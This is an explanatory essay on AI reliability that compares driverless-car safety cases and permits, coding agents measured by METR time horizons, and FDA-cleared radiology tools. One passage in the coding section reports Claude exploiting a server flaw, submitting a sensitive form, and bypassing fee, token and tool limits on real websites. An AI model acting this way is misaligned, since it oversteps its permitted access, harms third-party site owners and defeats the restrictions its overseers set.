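When no statistic can settle whether a system is safe, its developer can still set out its full argument for others to criticize. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo starts with the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. It then groups the possible hazards, sets a standard for each group, and gathers tests, simulations and other evidence to show that the cars meet it. Waymo later uses its crash statistics to check whether the argument was right.

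In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases too and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to release. These stages resemble the pilot services that Kalra and Paddock recommended for cars in 2016, because each stage can supply evidence for the next while exposing fewer people.

A safety case suits agents better than a failure rate does, because it can consider what an agent is able to do as well as how it usually behaves. A developer might show that an office agent can pay only approved suppliers, which limits the damage even if nobody can estimate how often the agent will try to pay someone else. OpenAI uses such controls during training: its most capable models have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers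 can test these controls directly and repeatedly, but they still need a way to notice when to give the order, and 35 seconds may be too long if the harm is a single bank transfer.

A safety case can address only the hazards that someone has thought of. Waymo had a safety case and a formal release process when its taxis started driving into closed freeway lanes, and it learned of the fault from what happened on the road. The developer of an AI agent will find it harder to learn of faults this way if the agent's mistakes don't lead to police reports. Outside reviewers can find gaps in a safety case, but a review that finds none shows only that the case addresses the known hazards.

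## Permits and liability: whether law keeps automated driving narrow

Under rules adopted in April 2026, California requires a safety case from any company that wants to run driverless cars commercially, and it approves the places where they may drive. The geofences around driverless taxis are therefore evidence about the limits of narrow AI only if the taxis stay inside them because their software can't cope elsewhere. If the main reason is that officials haven't approved other areas, AI might spread much faster in work that needs no permit.

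### How California widens or cuts a permit

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers to ride in it. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the commission reviews a passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car and what staff do about hostile people outside it.

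The California DMV's permit specifies the car's operating domain. According to the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company proposes this domain and lists conditions the car can't handle, such as snow, fog or construction zones. It must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. So the law requires a geofence but leaves the company to draw it. A company that trusted its car everywhere could propose the whole state and try to persuade the DMV that the risk was reasonable.

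Before applying, the maker of an ordinary-sized car must test it for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These distances are too short to prove much about safety, because even 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. Most of the evidence that the car is safe must therefore come from the safety case.

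A company needs new approval to add an area, a type of road or a model of car, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or to start driving in a condition it had excluded, such as fog. Expanding where or in what conditions its cars may drive normally requires another 25,000 test miles, about as far as Waymo's whole fleet drives in an hour.

The DMV can also restrict a permit by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a person in the car again. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways in November. The company gets the permission back by showing the DMV how it fixed the fault.

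Waymo has gone through the commission's process four times.

| Area | DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the commission | Commission approval | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
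| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The latest expansion took almost nine months after the DMV approved it, though Waymo spent 68 days of that time preparing its filing. In May the commission's staff asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety when the service breaks down. San Diego's transit agency had protested, arguing that stalled taxis could block its trolley tracks and that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. The staff rejected both points as outside their authority, because the DMV is responsible for safety on the road and the commission had already refused to give cities a veto.

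### Lighter and stricter rules elsewhere

Texas requires much less. It began enforcing an authorisation requirement for commercial driverless services only on 28 May 2026. A company now fills in an online form and declares, among other things, that its vehicles are insured, can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation is free, never expires and doesn't depend on where the vehicles will drive. Privately owned cars in personal use don't need one. The state can suspend a company whose cars are likely to cause serious injury, but must first give it time to correct the problem. Arizona also relies mainly on companies' own certifications.

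Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is closer to California's system. A federal authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves its operating area. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to shut the vehicle down remotely.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances. A driverless service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. California refused to give its cities roughly the same veto. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

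A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for automated driving in June 2026, but they are still pending. They require audited safety management, monitoring after sale and driving at least as good as a competent human's. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month away. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections on 30 July, so the UN regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The United States supported the rules but doesn't belong to that agreement.

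### Federal rules and cars without a steering wheel

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, investigates if it suspects a violation. The federal standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors. They set no performance requirements for software that replaces the driver, as NHTSA acknowledged in a decision quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first such requirements.

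Federal law has therefore influenced the shape of driverless cars much more than how well they drive. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a cab with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first tried to certify the cab on its own, which led to an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA exempted the cab from parts of eight standards, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. The exemption requires Zoox to operate under authorisations that may expand as its technology matures, according to NHTSA (2026). This requirement resembles California's staged approach, but it applies to Zoox only because the company needed an exemption.

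Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every federal standard instead of asking for an exemption. The day after the car entered service, NHTSA opened an investigation, partly to find out whether Tesla had decided that some standards didn't apply, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). The agency is meanwhile rewriting several standards for cars without manual controls, and says exemptions may eventually become unnecessary.

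The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House committee advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, would limit state and local authority over automated vehicles (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). If a final version overrode California's area-by-area approvals, that would be a good test of how much those approvals had held companies back.

### Who pays after a crash

With a supervised system, the duty to drive stays with the person behind the wheel. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

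In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, the first federal jury verdict on such a crash, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share, that limit would cut the $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

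After the verdict, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and then chosen not to stop people using it elsewhere. If courts accept that reasoning, a company could have to pay damages for omitting a geofence that no permit required. In its brief, the Chamber objects to imposing a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

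When nobody is driving, the law has to decide who is responsible for traffic violations. Under the bill published by the Texas Legislature, the engaged driving system counts as the vehicle's operator, but any traffic ticket goes to the company that holds the authorisation, or to the owner if there is no such company. Someone who bought a Cybercab for personal use could therefore be ticketed for a turn they could not have prevented. California police can now send the manufacturer a notice when its car commits a moving violation.

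Tickets are a small part of the cost, and the law handles injury claims differently. Waymo develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so an injured person has an obvious company to sue. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable without proof of fault. In Britain, when a car driving itself causes a crash, an insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

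Insurance gives companies a reason to stay where they have a safety record. Suppose the average injury claim costs $100,000, and a cautious insurer charges for the highest crash rate that the evidence allows with 95% confidence. After 380,000 miles without a claim, the insurer would charge about 79 cents a mile, far more than the 23 cents a mile that, by the earlier estimate, Waymo was earning before fixed costs. After 10 million miles without a claim, it would charge 3 cents. Most of that record would still be relevant in the next suburb, but much less would be on snowy mountain roads. So an insurer might favour gradual expansion even where the state doesn't require it. The effect is probably weaker for the largest companies, since California lets manufacturers insure themselves.

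### Geofences in states that don't require them

Companies have kept geofences in Texas, which suggests that permits are not the main reason for them. Tesla geofenced its Austin service at launch, eleven months before Texas enforced any authorisation requirement, and the latest boundary still encloses only about a quarter of 1% of the state. Waymo has also opened in individual Texas cities, including Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, rather than statewide.

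Even in California, Waymo doesn't use all the territory it has permission for. In August 2026 it gained final approval for the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego, while still testing in Sacramento. When California closed its freeways to Waymo in November, the company also stopped freeway rides in states that hadn't required it to.

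Private cars are a cleaner test than taxis, because taxi companies also have practical reasons for a boundary. Texas requires no authorisation for personal use, so state permits weren't stopping Tesla from letting its Texan customers take their eyes off the road. But according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026), Tesla was still predicting in October 2026 that it would offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in mid-2027. Dow notes that the company had made similar predictions for a decade.

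That leaves reliability and liability as the most likely explanations. They are hard to separate because a company that expected very few crashes would worry less about paying for them. The Benavides award shows why such a company might still worry, since punitive damages can be several times the cost of the injuries.

### Services that had to wait for permission

Some delays come mainly from the law. InsideEVs reported that Zoox couldn't run a paid service with its demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles until it received an exemption, and that it still needed permits from both California agencies. Cruise never got the exemption it sought for the Origin, its own cab without manual controls. When GM shelved the Origin in 2024, its chief executive, Mary Barra, cited regulatory uncertainty about the design as well as cost.

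Trucks show the effect of law even more clearly. Until April 2026, California prohibited automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, even for testing. In Texas, Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Aurora soon put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer, so companies can limit one another even where the state does not.

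Waymo's wait in San Diego also seems to have been largely administrative. The DMV had accepted the safety of the driving by November 2025, and the commission's later questions were about passengers. But permit delays can also result from the technology itself. Officials ask for evidence that a car is safe, and a company with a less reliable car will usually need longer to provide it.

The law therefore explains a good deal about when services opened and which vehicles they use, but much less about why they all have boundaries. A permit also limits the conditions in which a car may drive, but not how its software is trained.

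### Work that needs no permit

In most software and office work, no agency like the DMV has to approve an AI agent before people use it. A developer can release an agent in every city on the same day, and users can give it new kinds of work the following week. A general agent could therefore spread through offices faster than driverless cars have spread through cities, even if it were less reliable.

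Waymo and Tesla run their own taxis, so they expect to pay when one hits somebody. That may explain why they seem to have set sensible limits in Texas without being told to. The developer of an office agent usually sells it to another business, which bears much of the loss from a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after a chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Unless contracts or courts pass such costs back to developers, they will have less reason than a taxi company to restrict where people use their product.

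Lighter regulation also leaves less evidence of failures. An employer may have no duty to report an AI agent's mistakes to anyone outside the business, so the same fault could recur in thousands of offices before anyone noticed the pattern.

Medicine and law are different because the state licenses the people who practise them. Some medical software also needs its own approval. A general model may be able to draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed lawyer or doctor generally has to take responsibility for the result, much like the driver of a supervised car. The AI can spread widely without becoming independent, as Tesla's driver assistance did, and the person who remains responsible may gradually stop checking its work.

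## Coding agents: work in which mistakes can be corrected

A *coding agent* is a general-purpose model with tools that let it read a project's files, change them and run the result. Programmers need no permit to use coding agents, and they adopted them quickly. Self-driving cars, by contrast, still use systems that only drive, even though Waymo trains part of its system with Gemini.

Programming tolerates much more error than driving does, so this comparison doesn't by itself show that general training works for code and not for roads. A coding agent can be useful at a failure rate that would rule out any self-driving taxi, no matter how its makers trained it.

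### Tests, review and second attempts

A programmer usually works on a copy of the program. Version-control software keeps every earlier version, so a team can restore yesterday's code in seconds if today's is broken. Before releasing a change, the team can run *tests*, small programs that check whether the code gives the right output for known inputs, and a colleague can review the change. If the change fails either check, the agent tries again, whereas a car can't retake a junction it has misjudged.

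Checks and retries can make a mediocre agent's accepted changes much more reliable. Suppose half of an agent's changes are correct, and all of those pass the tests, along with 5% of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until a change passes, 50% of its attempts are correct and 2.5% are wrong but pass, so about 4.8% of the accepted changes are wrong. A reviewer who catches four-fifths of those mistakes lowers the figure to about 1%, with no improvement in the model.

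This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only partly true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an agent based on GPT-5 several times on each of a set of programming and research tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could therefore raise its success rate on these tasks from about half to about two-thirds, but not much further, whereas ten independent attempts at even odds would have raised it to 99.9%.

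Catching mistakes also depends on how good the tests are. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a chip company that didn't review code by default, because its tests were so thorough that review added little. It shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu thinks some of its practices suit AI-written code, but notes that few software companies have testers as skilled as that company's. By April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison was saying in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that the bottleneck in software had moved to testing.

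### Driving and software on one scale

METR compares AI systems by their time horizons. Skilled people first do each task to show how long it takes. The researchers then have AI agents attempt the same tasks, fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes several times faster than the person would. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

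In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, including mathematics contests, science questions and the use of websites. It used nine existing benchmarks instead of new experiments. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does in software, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

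METR needed a separate method for driving. It took the average distance that users of Tesla's FSD drove between disengagements, the moments when the human takes over. This figure came from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted them to time at 30 and 60 miles an hour, respectively. It then multiplied the average time by ln 2, or about 0.69. If disengagements come at a constant rate, half of all drives of the resulting length will finish without one.

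Tesla's horizon was doubling about every 20 months. The horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. The horizon for METR's own software tasks was doubling about every four months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months becomes eight times as long, while one that doubles every four months becomes about 33,000 times as long.

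METR warned that drivers may use FSD only where they expect it to work. It saw a bigger problem in the absence of Waymo, which was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the data needed to include it. The 20-month figure is therefore based on one company's customers in supervised cars, and may be a poor guide to the best driverless systems. The difference in data sources also makes software look better. The driving figures come from real roads, whereas METR expects benchmarks to be easier than the work they represent, because developers can run and score them cheaply and so train models to do well on them.

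### Why software improved faster

METR used a 50% success rate for both kinds of work, so the much higher standard a taxi has to meet can't directly explain why Tesla's horizon grew more slowly. But low error tolerance can also slow training.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop, in which better software drove in more realistic conditions and collected better data for the next version. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap". They expect it to hold back agents that book travel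 or serve customers too, since mistakes there do less harm than on the road but still too much for an agent to learn by making them.

Some faults appear only in real-world use. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a group of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another.

This limit does not apply to much of programming. A developer can have a model attempt the same problem thousands of times on disposable copies of a program, and use tests to reward the attempts that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to this kind of reinforcement learning.

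Error tolerance can't explain everything, though, because general models were much worse at some other work where mistakes do little harm. In METR's comparison, their time horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, yet a botched click on a test website does no more harm than a botched line of code. In one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% of the sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even though the models had often planned the right steps. A car also needs to locate things precisely, and Waymo found that its own vision-language model was too poor at spatial reasoning and too slow to steer. A coding agent, by contrast, can take minutes to think and run on a data centre's computers.

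Generality also has a commercial advantage, because the developer of a coding model can spread its development cost over all the model's uses, while the developer of a driving system has to recover the whole cost from driving.

I think programmers could use agents that still failed often mostly because coding tolerates errors, and that this tolerance also explains much of why the agents then improved so fast. General training gave the agents a broad start and a large market. To separate the effects of error tolerance and general training, someone would have to compare a general model with one trained only on code, on the same work, both where mistakes do little harm and where they do a lot.

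### Horizons too long to measure

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its published results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and estimating it requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. The tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours. When an agent completes nearly all the tasks in such a set, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the choice of curve. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

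METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 that included some much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

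The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

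Equal proportional increases in task length don't add equal difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

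### From 50% to 99.9%

A 50% success rate is far too low for a taxi. The simplest way to estimate the horizon at a higher success rate is to assume that failures come at a constant rate throughout a task. If the mean time to failure is *τ*, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), and the horizon at success probability *p* is −*τ* ln *p*. A 16-hour horizon at 50% gives *τ* = 16/ln 2, or about 23 hours. At 99.9%, the horizon is then 23 hours × 0.001, or about 83 seconds.

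Human drivers do far better. They have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, according to Waymo's benchmark for the streets it drives on. At 15 miles an hour, that is one every 17,700 hours, so their 99.9% horizon is nearly 18 hours, about 765 times the agent's. The agent would close that gap in just under three years if its horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in 16 years at the rate METR found for Tesla. The comparison is strict because it treats every failed coding task like an injury crash, though most hurt nobody.

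The constant failure rate is also probably wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed it as a starting assumption but gave it up after Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data. Hamilton used a *Weibull distribution*, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is *e*^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*). The scale *λ* sets how long the system tends to last, and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model tested. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

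If the failure rate falls as a task goes on but the 50% horizon stays the same, more of the failures must come early. This makes short tasks less reliable and very long tasks more reliable. The other horizons in the table are calculated from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. In METR's curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
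|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| METR's curve | 3.2 hours | 4.8 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 1 second |

METR can check the 80% column, but nobody can yet check the others. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, which agrees with METR's curve. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull fitted the data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

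I doubt that the last column describes how often an agent makes mistakes in routine work. Hamilton's estimate of *k* for humans is 0.37, so by the same formula a person with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take up to about a thousandth of a second. Skilled engineers are better than that. The curves probably reflect how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, including whether the person or agent knows how to do them. Crash rates are different, because nearly every licensed driver knows how to do nearly every trip.

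### The march of nines

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI would need the same long effort to become reliable at production software as at driving. His rule that each further "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work comes from about five years at Tesla, in which he thought his team had gained two or three nines. He exempted casual programming, but said a mistake in software that people depend on could do almost unbounded harm, such as leaking millions of Social Security numbers.

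Karpathy's rule and METR's exponential trend are compatible. If developers do the same amount of work each year, his rule implies that the time between failures grows tenfold at regular intervals. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so with a constant failure rate, one nine takes about a year at the latest software pace and five and a half years at Tesla's. With *k* at 0.6, the software estimate rises to about 20 months, because a tenfold increase in *λ* cuts failures on short tasks only fourfold. People who accept Karpathy's rule can therefore still disagree widely about how long each nine will take.

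Patel raised several objections. He said that a driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. He added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. He also suggested that much of the decade spent on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which general models now supply, so moving an agent into a new kind of work might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still had many gaps, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

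In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already argued against generalising from cars. In 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He lost, and Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, about three years late. He accepted that the distance from "pretty good" to "actually good enough" is larger than it looks from outside, and expected this to apply throughout machine learning. But he thought it a mistake to conclude that reliability would hold back most work, because driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, with long easy stretches and rare moments when the driver must not fail, whereas software engineers can test their code and think it over.

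### What agents could do by late 2026

Christiano's argument has held up well for programming. In October 2025 Karpathy said that companies couldn't use agents like employees because "they just don't work", and he expected fixing that to take about a decade. Thirteen months later agents could finish a week's worth of well-specified work, though they were far less reliable than a self-driving taxi and still failed at half of such tasks.

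In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Their case now depends less on whether agents can write code. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the building, but that better models alone won't be enough to compress the other two parts.

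METR's November results fit the first half of that argument. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software checks the result, so an agent can pass every test and still produce work that a colleague wouldn't accept.

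Better models may still overcome the problem, since these results describe the models of late 2026 on tasks that developers have only begun to train for. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that capability and reliability differ and that organisations adopt AI slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. In software, as Willison observed, the slowest part of the work has already moved from writing code to checking it, and it could move again if models learn to check code well.

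### Mistakes that nobody can revert

Tests cover only what people thought to test, and an agent that misunderstands a request may write tests with the same misunderstanding. Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, describes a senior engineer who became more doubtful about AI after features he had generated with Claude Code crashed his company's product more than once. A team can usually withdraw a faulty feature, which limits the damage to downtime, but this can't retrieve private data that has already leaked. Karpathy also warned of bad code accumulating and bringing more security holes, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* Such faults can go unnoticed, and therefore uncorrected, for years.

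Agents can also do harm while they work, before there is any code to test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact.

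The usual safeguards do little here. Version control covers only the programmer's own project, so it can't withdraw a form sent to someone else's server, and a retry may send the form again. A reviewer who reads the finished code may never learn which websites the agent visited. If a test checks only whether the agent obtained the data, an agent that bypassed the fee would pass, and training on that test would reward the bypass.

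Mistakes in programming are therefore easy to correct only while the agent's actions stay inside the project. Within a minute, an agent may edit a file, which is easy to undo, and submit a form, which often isn't, and a time horizon doesn't distinguish between them. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this narrowed the conditions in which the system works so that its mistakes couldn't affect strangers. The drawback is that those evaluations can no longer show directly how Claude behaves on the live web.

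## Radiology: approved tools and the specialists who use them

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans, an economist who was there, remembers none of the other speakers on stage objecting.

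Those ten years have passed, and the United States has about 10% more radiologists than when they began. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans are older and more of them have insurance, and partly because AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

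If medical students had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be worse. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so hospitals would have started to notice the missing specialists around 2022. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton later admitted he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, but still thought the general direction was right.

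### How a tool gets approved

A typical approved tool looks for one finding on one kind of scan. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes one that helps radiologists find brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Developers train a neural network on scans that specialists have labelled, until it gives high scores to scans with the finding and low scores to the rest. They choose the score above which the tool raises an alert, freeze the software and run it on a fixed set of scans that it has never processed. They then report its *sensitivity*, the share of scans with the finding that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of scans without the finding that it does not flag.

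Testing a radiology tool is much easier than testing a driverless car. Hospitals keep old scans together with the eventual diagnosis, so a developer who needs 100 aneurysms can get them from an archive, while Waymo has to drive until it meets a rare event or simulate one. If the tool finds 95 of the 100, its true sensitivity on similar scans probably lies between 89% and 98%. Developers can also test on old scans without worrying that the software's output would have changed them, whereas other traffic reacts to what a Waymo car does.

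The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of these tools through a process called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA reviews the software as submitted, so a maker that wants to change it later generally has to apply again, unless the FDA has accepted a plan for that change in advance.

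In October 2025 the FDA received a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai to exempt four kinds of radiology software from this review under certain conditions. The company offered to monitor its products after sale if the FDA relaxed the review for makers that already had a similar device on the market. The FDA refused, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. 康's *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (2026) reports that the final order took effect on 17 September 2026.

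The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries at its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters, or roughly 1,200, are for radiology. The total doesn't show how much of radiology the tools cover, because a process based on equivalence to existing devices encourages companies to make more versions of them. It is also weak evidence that patients benefit. Researchers reviewed 691 of the devices and found that only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial.

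### Why hundreds of tools don't add up to the job

Suppose a hospital ran 20 tools on every chest scan, each with a specificity of 95%. If their errors were independent, 64% of patients with none of the 20 conditions would set off at least one alert (1 − 0.95^20), and somebody would have to check it. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down for this reason.

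The 20 tools would also miss any condition that none of them was built to detect. Software that detects only aneurysms won't report a tumour in the same scan, so a radiologist still has to examine the whole image and may save little time even when the tool is right. Tools save more time when they take over a whole task. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped to develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

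Interpretation also depends on facts outside the image. A radiologist needs the patient's history and earlier scans to judge whether a shadow on the lung is left over from last month's pneumonia or is new in someone who has smoked for 40 years. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when AI takes over one of these tasks, doctors spend the time on the others.

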